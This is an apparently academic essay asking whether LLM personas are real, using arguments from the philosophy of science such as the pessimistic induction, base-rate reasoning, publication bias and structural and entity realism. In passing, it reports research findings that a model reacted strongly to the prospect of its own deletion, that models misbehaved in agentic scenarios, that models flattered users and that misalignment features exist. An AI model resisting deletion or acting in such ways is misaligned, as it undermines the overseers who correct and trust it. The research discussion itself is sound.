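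The rivals we can already name are no longer unconceived, but they give an idea of what might replace personas. One is response bias, at least for questionnaires. Another comes from *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), which looked for consistent trade-offs in 48 combinations of model and type of choice. Only five showed meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable structure. Claude Opus 4.1 reacted extremely strongly to the prospect of deletion and not at all to the other trade-offs. The paper suggests that such a model has separate triggers, each for one kind of threat, instead of a connected set of values. A persona realist could describe the model as a character who cares only about survival, but separate triggers seem to be a simpler explanation.

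Ajayi and colleagues mention a third rival view, which treats a model as a superposition of very many possible characters, with no stable values of its own. This view keeps the idea of characters and drops only the idea that one of them lasts, so it is closer to the persona selection model than to a rejection of personas. Descriptions of a network's working style, such as how often it plans its next step, depart further from personas because they need not mention a character.

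Critics doubt that Kyle Stanford's historical evidence shows as much as he claims. Ruhmkorff grants that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives to their theories, but points out that this doesn't mean there are always alternatives to notice. The historical sample is also biased, since it consists of theories that scientists later replaced. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the danger of missing an alternative depends on how the scientific community is organised and how long a theory has been around. By that standard, the persona account deserves more caution than most established science, because it is only a few years old and critics have had little time to think of something better.

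Kyle Stanford's argument also does not cover some of the failures. Frost-Arnold, in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, notes that scientists often did think of the right alternative and rejected it. Ptolemy, for example, considered whether the Earth rotates and decided that it does not. Response bias is a similar case, since psychologists knew about it in people long before anyone gave a questionnaire to a chatbot.

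Other mistakes involved no elimination. Physicists had generalised about how electrical resistance falls with temperature without realising that their measurements were unrepresentative. In 1911, Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury's resistance drops rapidly to zero below a certain temperature. Frost-Arnold calls this kind of mistake "unconceived unrepresentativeness", and the term describes the GPT-4o case almost exactly. GPT-4o showed a preference whenever it had to choose, and this looked like a general preference until someone added the option of not choosing.

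Kyle Stanford doubts only some claims about things we cannot see. According to Frost-Arnold, he accepts that microscopic organisms exist, because the evidence for them does not depend on ruling out other explanations. Realists about internal states could make a similar case from intervention experiments such as Nadaf's, which are direct evidence that certain directions inside a model affect its output. But calling those directions a character trait still requires ruling out other descriptions of them.

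## How the failures were collected and what base rates do to the argument

Nobody has counted how many persona descriptions have been proposed or how many of them have failed. Researchers have published many failed trait predictions, but they did not choose which ones to publish at random. Even a complete list of failures would be hard to interpret without the *base rate*, here the share of all proposed descriptions that are true. Philosophers have raised both problems against Laudan's list of discarded theories.

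### A good test that passes many false theories

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 theories are true, and that 95% of true theories and 5% of false ones are successful. Then 47.5 true theories succeed (0.95 × 50) and so do 47.5 false ones (0.05 × 950). Half the successful theories are false, even though success is a good test that raises a theory's chance of being true from 5% to 50%. In terms of odds,

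odds that a successful theory is true = (50 / 950) × (0.95 / 0.05) = 1

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, used this kind of reasoning against Laudan. Wray (2013), in *Success and truth in the realism/anti-realism debate*, explains that Lewis's figures reproduce Laudan's guess of six successful false theories for every successful true one. In Lewis's example, 5 of 125 theories are true. Four in five true theories succeed, as does one in five false theories, so 4 of the successful theories are true and 24 are false. Laudan's list may therefore show only that true theories used to be rare, not that success is a poor guide to truth.

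Wray replies that this does little to help realists, who need most successful theories to be true. On Lewis's figures, a successful theory has a 1 in 7 chance of being true and an unsuccessful one has a 1 in 97 chance, so the test is useful mainly for rejecting theories. Even with more generous figures, where one theory in ten is true and the test errs one time in ten, half the successful theories are false.

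Persona realists can use Lewis's point to answer form (b), the argument that successful descriptions were later overturned. Early researchers may have proposed mostly false descriptions, for instance because they relied on one questionnaire format. If half of today's descriptions are true, then out of every 1,000 tested the same way, 475 true descriptions and 25 false ones would succeed, so 95% of the successful descriptions would be true.

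But the 5% figure is generous for personas, because chatbots behave alike in many situations and a false description can easily make correct predictions. Even if half of all descriptions are true, when false ones succeed half the time, only about 66% of the successful descriptions are true. Realists would have to show both that descriptions have improved and that the tests are hard for false descriptions to pass.

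### Both sides need the base rate

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, also apply this objection to realists. They compare the no-miracles argument to a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 in 1,000 will test positive and only one of them will be ill. A patient who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of being ill, though many people would guess 95%. Realists make the same mistake if they infer that successful theories are probably true just because false theories rarely succeed.

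They argue that realists face a problem whether or not we know the base rate of true theories. If we know it, we must already have some other way of telling which theories are true, and the no-miracles argument is unnecessary. If we don't, the argument works only if we assume that a fair number of theories are true, which is what anti-realists dispute. Anti-realists have a similar problem, because they must assume that true theories are as rare now as they were in the past.

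Magnus and Callender conclude that philosophers should give up *wholesale* arguments about all of science and make *retail* arguments about particular things. When physicists discovered the W particle, for example, they had to rule out other processes that could leave similar traces. They could use separate, well-tested theories to estimate how often those processes occur.

"This model is agreeable" is a retail claim in this sense, and persona researchers have an advantage over historians of science in testing such claims. Lewis wanted a random sample of theories known to be false, to see how many were successful anyway. Nobody has done this for the history of science, but persona researchers could do a version of it. They could train some copies of a model to be agreeable across many situations and others not to be, then count how often the description "agreeable" correctly predicts the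 behavior of the copies that lack the trait. That would measure the false-positive rate directly. It would not show what share of the descriptions people propose for ordinary models are true, so a wholesale argument for or against persona realism would still lack a base rate.

Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, doubts that this base rate makes sense for theories. Lewis's reply depends on a large pool of theories that were both false and unsuccessful, and it is unclear whether that pool includes every proposal in every journal or only those by eminent scientists. Persona descriptions are easier to list, and the 32 combinations of high and low Big Five traits are one possible pool. But anyone could lower the base rate by adding a thousand silly descriptions, so it is meaningful only if researchers chose the pool beforehand and for good reasons.

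### When the turnover is all in one seat

In 2002 Marc Lange described another mistake, the *turnover fallacy*. Saatsi illustrates it with a new member of a ten-person company board who hears that its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. Nine members may have stayed throughout while the tenth seat changed hands 240 times, so the newcomer can't infer that most of the board will be gone within a year. A long list of discarded theories could likewise come from a few unsettled subjects. Lange argued that to conclude that most current theories are false, we need evidence that at most times in the past, most of the theories accepted at that time were false.

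The same could happen with personas. Suppose people describe a chatbot in ten ways. Nine of the descriptions stay correct, but people have to replace the one about its politics 20 times because it keeps turning out wrong. Of the 30 descriptions ever accepted, 20 were false, but at any moment at least nine of the ten were true. The shopkeeper Claudius is a small example because "harmless" held up well while other descriptions of it failed.

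Fahrbach (2011) points out in *How the growth of science ends theory change* that Laudan's examples came from many sciences, so Lange's worry does little to weaken his list. Failed persona descriptions also cover several subjects, including the Big Five, political views, the value of lives in different countries and harmlessness, but they are less varied in method, since so many came from multiple-choice answers. If Laudan's list serves only as counterexamples to the inference from success to truth, as Saatsi argues, it doesn't matter which fields the examples came from.

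### Old theories, new theories and random samples

A sample supports a conclusion about a population only if it resembles that population, and random selection is the usual way to make this likely. Ruhmkorff reports in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* that several critics, including Moti Mizrahi, object that past theories are not a random sample of all theories. Laudan chose his theories because they were successful and false, and choosing famous chatbot failures biases the sample in the same way.

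Ruhmkorff adds that theories about one subject are not independent, because at most one of them can be true. If the detective Poirot clears five suspects, he becomes more suspicious of the rest instead of inferring that nobody committed the murder. Similarly, if a model isn't very agreeable, the chance that it is moderately or slightly agreeable goes up.

However, the model may have no stable level of agreeableness. Ruhmkorff considers a similar possibility with an urn that may have leaked the one ball we are looking for. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that the model has no stable level and an 18% chance of each of five levels. If tests rule out four of the levels, the probability of the remaining level rises to 0.18 / 0.28, or about 64%, and the probability of no stable level rises to 36%. Failed descriptions therefore support both the sceptic and the remaining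 description, by amounts that depend on the starting probabilities.

Fahrbach argues that Laudan's sample is also badly out of date if we measure the history of science by work done instead of by years. The number of scientists and of journal articles has doubled every 15 to 20 years, so at least 80% of all scientific work dates from after 1950. All the theories on Laudan's list were abandoned during the first 5% of all scientific work. Since 1950, the most successful theories, such as evolution and the periodic table, have been stable. Theories of light changed at least four times between 1600 and 1915, while scientists in all fields published about three million articles. At that rate per article, today's output of over six million articles a year would bring more than six such changes annually.

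The argument's obvious weakness is that every generation could have made it. If scientific work doubles every 20 years, seven-eighths of it always dates from the previous 60 years, in 1890 as much as today. Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, calls the argument a tacit appeal to epistemic privilege. Fahrbach (2016), in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, argues that the present really is different because today's best theories have far more predictive success than any refuted theory had.

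Persona realists can't use much of this argument. Giving more weight to recent work would rightly reduce the importance of results from 2023 and 2024, including many of the questionnaire studies. But predictions have continued to fail for newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the later of the two studies by Lynch and colleagues. And no persona description has a predictive record close to that of the periodic table.

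One part of Fahrbach's argument does apply to chatbots. He notes that chemists implicitly test the periodic table in every reaction, because an anomaly could turn up at any time. Similarly, every ordinary conversation with a chatbot tests whether the description "polite" fits it. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users must pass this test extremely often, but papers almost never report these successes.

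### How a failure gets into print

Suppose that researchers make 1,000 trait predictions and 70% of them succeed. Failures are more surprising, so half of the 300 failures appear in print but only a tenth of the 700 successes. Readers then see 150 failures and 70 successes. Failures make up 68% of the published cases, although only 30% of the predictions failed. In general,

published odds of failure = true odds of failure × (publication rate of failures / publication rate of successes)

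which here is (300 / 700) × (0.5 / 0.1), or about 2.1.

Selective publication can also hide failures. If advocates of personas publish half of 700 successes and a tenth of 300 failures, readers see 350 successes and 30 failures, a success rate of 92%. A reader who finds that 68% of published predictions failed, but doesn't know the publication rates, can conclude very little about the true failure rate. It would be 30% if failures are five times as likely to be published as successes, 68% if both are equally likely, and about 91% if successes are five times as likely.

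Both biases probably affect the record on personas. Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios in which models misbehave, and journalists report on chatbots that threaten users. In the other direction, Zhang and colleagues chose their personality features partly because steering with them worked. Wang and colleagues kept the ten features out of 1,000 that most strongly caused misalignment. That is a sensible way to find a cause, but it doesn't measure how common such features are.

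The balance of published results may also change over time. In medicine, Ruhmkorff reports, striking positive results reach major journals sooner and more often than other results, and some of them are flukes. Once people believe a positive result, a refutation becomes newsworthy. Research on personas may have followed a similar course, with favourable questionnaire results in 2023 and many critical ones since.

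The choice of models is another source of bias. Academic researchers often use small open models because they are cheap to run and their internal activity can be examined. Their answers tend to vary more with wording, which inflates the number of failures. But much of the best evidence for persona traits, including the steering experiments, also comes from small open models, so excluding them would weaken the evidence on both sides. The models are also often obsolete by the time a study appears.

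Some models also turn up again and again. GPT-4o was one of the models that Han and colleagues tested, it was the one whose preferences among countries Khan and colleagues made disappear, and it was the subject of OpenAI's flattery incident. Several failures from one model are worth less than the same number from different models. If a set of *n* results contains *m* from each model, and results from one model correlate at ρ, they are worth about

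n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. Thirty failures, ten from each of three models, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth only about five and a half.

Reviews of the literature can't easily correct for all this. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that researchers often work separately, each studying isolated traits with their own methods and checks. They include studies that only give a model a questionnaire and report the score, though they consider such studies of limited scientific value. Many of those studies make no prediction about behavior, so they can't contribute to a failure rate.

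### What counts as one failure

The failure rate also depends on what we count. Suppose the same 1,000 predictions cover ten models and five traits, with 20 predictions for each trait in each model. In 40 of the 50 combinations of model and trait, 15 of the 20 predictions succeed. In the other ten combinations, one for each model, only 10 of the 20 succeed, which is no better than tossing a coin. The total is still 700 successes.

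| Unit | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | The prediction was wrong | 30% |
| Trait in one model | No better than chance | 20% |
| Model | At least one trait no better than chance | 100% |
| Paper | Reports a failed trait in every model | 100% |

If the ten bad combinations all belonged to two models, the failure rate for models would drop from 100% to 20%, even though no prediction had changed. All of these units are valid, but counting papers is the least useful because it gives a study of two models the same weight as a study of eighty. Someone who wants to rely on a description in a single conversation should count predictions, and someone asking whether a particular trait is real should count traits within models.

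Real data show the same problem. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions, predictions about "AI agents in general" had a slightly higher average correlation with behaviour than predictions about the model itself. The general predictions did better in five evaluations and the self-predictions in three, with one tie. A team that had run only the misuse test would have reported a large advantage for the general predictions (+0.43 against +0.06), while a team that had run only one of the policy-compliance tests would have reported an advantage for the self-predictions (+0.22 against +0.02).

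The failure rate also depends on whether untested claims are counted. Ruhmkorff discusses a 2005 study by John Ioannidis of 45 highly cited medical articles. Later research contradicted 16% of them and found that another 16% had overstated the effect by at least a factor of two. Together these make up about a third of all the articles, but 41% of those that anyone had tried to replicate. Nobody knows how the untested ones would have done. For personas the untested share must be far larger, since most descriptions of chatbots are never formally tested.

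What counts as a single test is also open to choice. Wray points out that it might be one correct prediction or a series of ten. Suppose each prediction independently succeeds 80% of the time for true persona descriptions and 20% of the time for false ones. If a description must get all ten right, almost no false descriptions will pass, but only about 11% of true ones will. A critic who requires a perfect series can therefore report that nearly 90% of descriptions fail even if all of them are true.

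### Designing a fair sample

To estimate how often persona-level predictions succeed, researchers would have to decide what to sample before seeing any results. They could list the available models, a set of traits and a large collection of real conversations and tasks, then draw combinations at random. They could draw rare but dangerous situations more often, since these deserve extra attention, and give each one less weight in the final average.

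For each combination, forecasters would see only the persona description and the situation. Before anyone runs the model, they would publicly register the probability of a particular action, such as the model giving in. The registration should also fix the unit, the definition of success and the analysis, and the researchers should publish every result.

Other forecasts, made without any persona description, would serve as a baseline. One could use only the wording of the prompt, and another the average behaviour of other models. A standard way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

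(p − o)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 0.8 chance of giving way scores 0.04 if the model gives way and 0.64 if it refuses. If persona forecasts average 0.18 and the best baseline averages 0.20, the description has reduced the error by 10%, and that is the success realism has to explain.

Such a study would need to be fairly large, but it would be feasible. Estimating a failure rate of about 30% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires roughly 320 independent predictions. If researchers test 20 predictions per model and results from the same model have a correlation of 0.1, they need about 940 predictions from 47 models. They would also have to repeat the study as new models appear.

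No study found so far does all of this, though Blandfort and Pawar come fairly close. They split the situations in eight of their nine evaluations into development and test sets, and kept the ninth evaluation out of development. They used the development sets to choose the wording of their questions, fixed their claims before looking at the test sets, and ran the final test once. They also dropped cases where behaviour was too noisy to predict, using a rule based only on the behaviour, so it could not favour any method. They published results for all fifteen prediction methods, including those that did badly.

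The predictions closest to persona-level ones treated each choice as a conflict between the model's stated values. These predictions had an average correlation with behaviour of only +0.09, ranging from −0.09 on demographic bias to +0.26 on lying under pressure. This is weak evidence against persona descriptions in general, because the models supplied the values and nobody tried a description based on their observed conduct. The evaluations were also public benchmarks, mostly of misconduct, rather than a random sample of model behaviour.

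The study by Williams and colleagues fills some of these gaps because it used real conversations and forecasts made before a model's release. Either design could test persona descriptions with little extra work if people also wrote forecasts from a one-page description of the model's character.

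## Keeping part of the persona description after failures

Someone who accepts that many persona descriptions have failed can still believe parts of them. Scientific realists responded similarly after Laudan published his list. They conceded that Fresnel and others had been wrong about a great deal, but argued that the parts of the old theories that produced the successes were right. These *selective realists* claim that those parts survive when scientists abandon the theory, as Votsis (2011) describes in *The Prospective Stance in Realism*. They disagree about which parts to keep.

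### What Psillos, Worrall and Hacking keep

Psillos keeps the properties a thing needed to play its role in the theory. The aether's role was to carry light waves. The electromagnetic field does that, so on his account physicists who wrote about the aether were referring to the field, and their belief that it was a mechanical material was an inessential mistake. He doesn't make the same argument for phlogiston, because its role was to escape from burning things, and no such substance escapes from them.

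John Worrall keeps only relations, a position called *structural realism*. His main example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, is the change from Fresnel's aether to Maxwell's field. Fresnel's equations say how much light a surface reflects. For light that hits glass head-on, the reflected share is

((n − 1) / (n + 1))²

where *n* measures how much the glass slows light down. For *n* = 1.5 this is 4%. Maxwell's theory gives the same equations, although it says that something quite different is vibrating. Worrall concludes that Fresnel was right about the structure of light and wrong about its nature.

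Ian Hacking's *entity realism* holds that we should believe in things that experimenters routinely use to change other things, even if our theories about them turn out to be wrong. After learning of an experiment in which physicists sprayed electrons and positrons onto a metal sphere, he wrote in 1983 that "if you can spray them, then they are real".

### Choosing the parts with hindsight

Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that realists choose which parts of a theory to keep by looking at what later scientists kept. That is easy to do for Fresnel's theory, but it doesn't tell us which parts of today's theories to believe. For that, we would need a test that people could have applied to the old theories at the time.

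The scientists' own judgement would have been a poor test of which parts of a theory were responsible for its success. Maxwell insisted that energy needs a material medium to travel between two bodies, so he considered essential the belief that Psillos calls inessential. The biologist August Weismann argued that the cells of a body could differ only if each kind received different hereditary material, which is also wrong. Lavoisier found it difficult to conceive of heat without a special fluid. If scientists like these misjudged which parts of their theories mattered, we may be misjudging ours.

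Kyle Stanford uses a different example against Worrall. Francis Galton proposed that a person's inheritance from one side of the family is

1/4 p + 1/8 pp + 1/16 ppp + …

where *p* is the contribution of the parent's generation, *pp* that of the grandparents' and so on. The law still correctly predicts the average distribution of some characteristics in a population. But geneticists no longer think that these fractions describe how inheritance works, so a successful equation can survive as a way of calculating without describing the structure of anything.

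The same objection applies to personas. After Han and colleagues found that agreeable personas hardly made models readier to give way, a realist could say that politeness had always been the part of "agreeable" responsible for its successful predictions. Perhaps it was, but most people who called a chatbot agreeable before the test would have included giving way. The realist should therefore say before the next test which part of the description will survive it. New models are available for such tests, so we can find out fairly soon whether realists can predict this accurately.

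### Keeping averages or narrower tendencies

The closest counterpart to Psillos's position is to drop trait names like "agreeable" and keep the part of the description that the predictions were based on. That part might be a broad average, such as "gives way in about 60% of disagreements".

A model's average score on a questionnaire can be extremely precise and still describe only one format of question. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire written for language models. The answers fell into five groups distinct from the Big Five, which supports dropping the human trait names. But the questionnaire measured the same characteristics with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the models' average scores on the two correlated at about −0.07. Random variation between runs doesn't explain this mismatch,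 because for seven models, scores calculated from the probabilities of each answer correlated at 0.999 with the averages over 30 runs.

Averages of what models do may be more useful than averages of what they say. To test whether models have a general tendency to give way, researchers could rank many models by how often they do so in 20 varied situations, then rank them again using 20 new ones. If the two rankings are unrelated, there is no such tendency for the persona description to keep. The working habits that Zhao and colleagues found would probably pass this kind of test, but nobody seems to have run it for giving way.

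A realist could instead keep narrower tendencies, like the if-then profiles of the children at Mischel and Shoda's summer camp. In experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, questions about a specific act predicted that act better than Big Five scores did. They also found that within a model, a stronger stated intention to be honest went with more honest behaviour (standardised coefficient 0.51), but between models the coefficient was only 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 0.62). Eleven models are too few to settle the matter, but stated intentions may help predict when a given model will be honest without showing which models are more honest.

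Narrow tendencies also stop being useful if there are too many of them. Dennett counts a pattern as real if describing it takes less space than listing every case, which gives a rough limit on their number. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives way in half of 200 situations. Listing the outcomes takes 200 bits. If a set of rules predicts 90% of them correctly, listing the exceptions takes about 94 bits, and each rule might take another ten. The total is then 174 bits with eight rules, but 204 with eleven, which is more than the original list. This version fails if a model's behaviour needs nearly as many rules as there are situations, or if the rules stop working in new situations.

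Whether the remaining tendencies deserve the name "persona" depends on how they fit together and whether they change when the model plays another character. Giving way on taste, holding firm on facts and being gentler with upset users together sound like a description of a tactful person, while eight unrelated rules would be a list of habits. If the tendencies stay the same across characters, they belong to the network, and "working style" is a better name for them.

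### Keeping the relations among traits

A structural realist about personas would give up the claim that a model has a certain level of agreeableness but keep claims about how its traits are related, for example that warmth goes with forgiveness. This position is safer only if those relations survive changes that alter the trait levels.

Yuan (2026), in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, found roughly the opposite. GPT-4o played American and Chinese-American personas and answered a 50-question Big Five test with the questions in different orders. Yuan compared two descriptions of each persona: its average scores on the five traits, and the pattern of correlations among its answers in a single run, which Yuan calls its geometry. Random ordering made the averages perform 21% worse. The geometry performed 42% worse when the personas had answered in different orders, but recovered to 84% when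 they shared an order, better than the 76% for the averages.

The geometry contains information that the averages miss, but only under matching conditions, and Yuan concludes that it is not intrinsic to the persona. Some of the collapse may come from the calculation, because correlations within a single run have to pair answers to different questions, and changing the order of the questions can change the pairs. The result still counts against the structural version, because a persona's structure should not depend on question order, just as Fresnel's equations hold for a pane of glass whichever measurement a physicist makes first.

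*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, September 2026) looks much more favourable. The researchers started with tens of millions of ratings that volunteers had given to about 2,000 fictional characters, on scales such as "cowardly–brave". Two traits count as close if the characters who score high on one also score high on the other. The researchers then had a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, respond to everyday situations as characters from opposite ends of each scale. They computed a direction for each trait from the model's internal activity, much as Anthropic had done for its persona vectors.

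This produced 385 directions and 73,920 pairs of traits. Across those pairs, closeness in the model correlated with closeness in the human ratings at 0.77, or 0.71 without pairs of near-synonyms. The two main dimensions of the model's directions were intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists have long found in people's impressions of one another.

The 0.77 correlation is probably somewhat too high. The prompts named characters whom the volunteers had rated highest or lowest on the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". If the prompts use the same character for cunning and another trait, the two directions will tend to be similar for that reason alone. On 220 scales where the researchers could compare methods, the correlation was 0.78 with the characters' names. It was still high, at 0.64, with only the trait words, which avoid this problem.

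The structure Geng and colleagues found is good evidence that the model has absorbed a human-like theory of character, but this doesn't mean that any persona it plays has the traits in that theory. Similarly, a cold person can know that warm people tend to be forgiving. Psychologists call people's beliefs about which traits go together in others an *implicit personality theory*. Geng and colleagues also say that they did not test whether the model uses this geometry when it writes.

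Geng and colleagues' other test shows why the distinction matters. It used lines of dialogue from 256 characters who had not appeared in the prompts. The personality profiles that the researchers read from the model's activity agreed with the volunteers' ratings at a median correlation of 0.33. The worst errors were for characters who talk differently from how they act. A structure that tracks how someone talks could easily misjudge such characters. Little John's blunt lines, for example, made him look cold, although people rate him as a warm companion.

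The two studies are therefore compatible. Yuan examined the answers of particular personas, while Geng and colleagues examined how a different model represents traits in general. A model may represent traits well even if a particular persona's answers are inconsistent.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, come closer to connecting the two. For each of 272 Taiwanese students, they gave 14 versions of Llama and Qwen models the student's real answers to one questionnaire and asked for the student's answers to six others. They then compared the correlations in the models' answers with those in the students' answers. The larger models reproduced the human pattern but exaggerated it. In the largest instruction-tuned Qwen model, differences between correlations were about 1.5 times as large as in people.

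The internal geometry of that model also correlated with the human pattern, at 0.66. Hsu and colleagues chose which layer to examine after the fact, the kind of hindsight Kyle Stanford complains about. But when they used a fixed rule, examining the layer 60% of the way through the network, the correlation was still 0.51.

The same Qwen model without instruction tuning is a harder problem for the structural version. Its answers also exaggerated the human correlations, by a factor of about 1.3, but its internal geometry hardly matched them (0.13). A model can apparently produce human-like relations among traits without the internal structure that was supposed to explain them, or at least without a form of it that this method detects.

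More recent models also reproduce some relations better than others. *Imperfectly Imperfect (2026)* compared 471 people with simulations of them. Conscientiousness correlated with enjoyment of thinking at 0.40 among the people and 0.46 in Claude Sonnet 5's simulations. Two tests of cognitive reflection correlated at 0.36 among the people but 0.88 in the simulations. A structural realist would have to say beforehand which relations models will reproduce, and nobody yet has a rule for predicting this.

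A structure may also survive merely because researchers keep using it. Stemeroff (2022) quotes Psillos's worry that scientists might retain structure merely as "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". For example, researchers who keep giving models questionnaires built around the Big Five will tend to find relations among the Big Five traits.

Researchers could test the structural version by taking two traits that lie close together in the model, such as warmth and forgiveness, and steering the model towards warmth. If it became no more forgiving than after steering towards an unrelated trait, that would refute the structural version, because the traits' closeness in the model would not carry over to its behaviour. Hsu and colleagues tried something similar on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one run, the effects of steering weakly matched the human pattern (a correlation of 0.28,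 p = 0.009). In a smaller run with directions found by another method, the match was not significant (0.14, p = 0.22).

Even if the relations pass, "persona" is a poor name for them, because they are the same whether the model plays a saint or a crook. They describe characters in general, and a persona would have to be a particular position in the structure they form.

### Keeping directions that researchers can manipulate

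The obvious candidates for Hacking's version are the internal directions that researchers use for steering. Adding a "sycophancy" direction to produce flattery is a start, but to meet Hacking's test, experimenters must also be able to use the direction as a tool for producing effects elsewhere. Researchers came close to this when they used Anthropic's persona vectors to pick out training conversations that made other copies of a model sycophantic.

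Some realists defend old theories by letting a word refer to whatever played the right causal role, so that "aether" meant the electromagnetic field. Kyle Stanford replies that the word may then refer to something real, but the theory still described it badly wrong, and realists wanted us to believe that description. His reply also applies to persona traits. If "agreeableness" means whichever direction makes a model give way, then agreeableness exists, but we have learned nothing about whether the model will also be kind or cooperative.

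A single straight direction may also be too simple. *PersonaManifold (2026)* treats personas as points on a curved surface inside the model. Distance along the surface was a better predictor of how similarly two personas behave than straight-line distance, and steering along the surface produced more coherent intermediate characters. The difference between the two methods was largest where the surface was most curved. An entity realist can accept this, since physicists have also revised their ideas about electrons many times. But then a direction is only a local approximation to whatever is real, as a flat city map is to the curved surface of the Earth.

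*Where is the Mind? (2026)* sets out hypotheses that make the entity version easier to test. The first is that persona vectors are single directions that shape a model's behaviour in most or all contexts. This would be false if a direction worked only on prompts like the ones researchers used to find it. The entity version would also be less plausible if a direction steered the model strongly, but removing it from ordinary conversations changed nothing.

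A single direction, even the "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found, is only one ingredient of a character. *Where is the Mind?* reserves the word "persona" for something larger, a stable region in the space that many such directions form together. "Stable" here means that the model's activity tends to return to the region after a disturbance. Researchers could test this by steering a model slightly away from the Assistant for one reply, then continuing with neutral text. If the activity stays where they pushed it, the Assistant is not a stable region in this sense. If the activity returns and the model's conduct returns with it, there would be good reason to call the region a persona.

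### Retreating to a distribution over personas

A realist who has lost all of these can retreat further and say, as the persona selection model allows, that a model has no single persona, only a probability distribution over many. In symbols, the probability of a reply *y* in a context *c* is

P(y | c) = Σ P(h | c) × P(y | h, c)

where the sum is over all the characters *h* that the model might be playing.

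The formula sets no limit on the characters, so we can invent one for every possible way of behaving and choose weights that make the formula fit any model, even one that answers at random. To make a claim about the world, the realist has to limit the characters and say how evidence changes the weights.

Suppose there are just two characters, equally likely at first. The kind one is tactful 90% of the time and gives way 90% of the time, while the gruff one does each 10% of the time. Before the conversation starts, the chance that the model will give way is 50%. One tactful reply raises the weight of the kind character to 0.9, and the chance of giving way becomes

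0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the model instead gives way half the time regardless of how tactful it has just been, this account is false. The realist can repair it by adding a tactful character who is stubborn and a gruff one who gives way. If all four characters are equally likely, tact no longer predicts whether the model gives way, so the new account fits the result but loses the prediction that made the old one useful. After a few such repairs, the distribution over characters only lists what the model has already done.

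A more general test is to vary the order of earlier answers. If the characters are stable, each answer multiplies a character's weight by some factor, and the order of multiplication doesn't affect the product. Researchers could therefore put the same twenty questions and answers into a conversation in many different orders and then ask one more question. On this account, the probabilities of the last answer should not change. Earlier shuffling experiments did not quite test this, because they also changed which questions came before a given item. If the probabilities did change, a defender could argue that the network gives too much weight to recent text, but researchers could test that too, since the same bias should then appear whichever characters are involved.

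Detailed persona descriptions offer another check on this account. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues report that a model's internal representations contract as the descriptions become richer, which they call "persona manifold collapse". We should expect some narrowing, because each added detail rules out characters. But two different detailed descriptions should produce more distinct characters than two vague ones. If adding detail makes a shy librarian and a boastful salesman behave more alike, the model isn't using the descriptions to choose between characters as the account requires.

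It still makes sense to speak of a distribution over personas if it contains only a few characters, each of whom behaves recognisably whenever they appear. The realist then gives up only the idea that one of them is always present. Users could still learn which character tends to appear when, as colleagues learn the patterns of a moody person. But if every conversation had a separate character, learning about one would not help anyone predict the next, and the word "persona" would add nothing to a record of what the model wrote.
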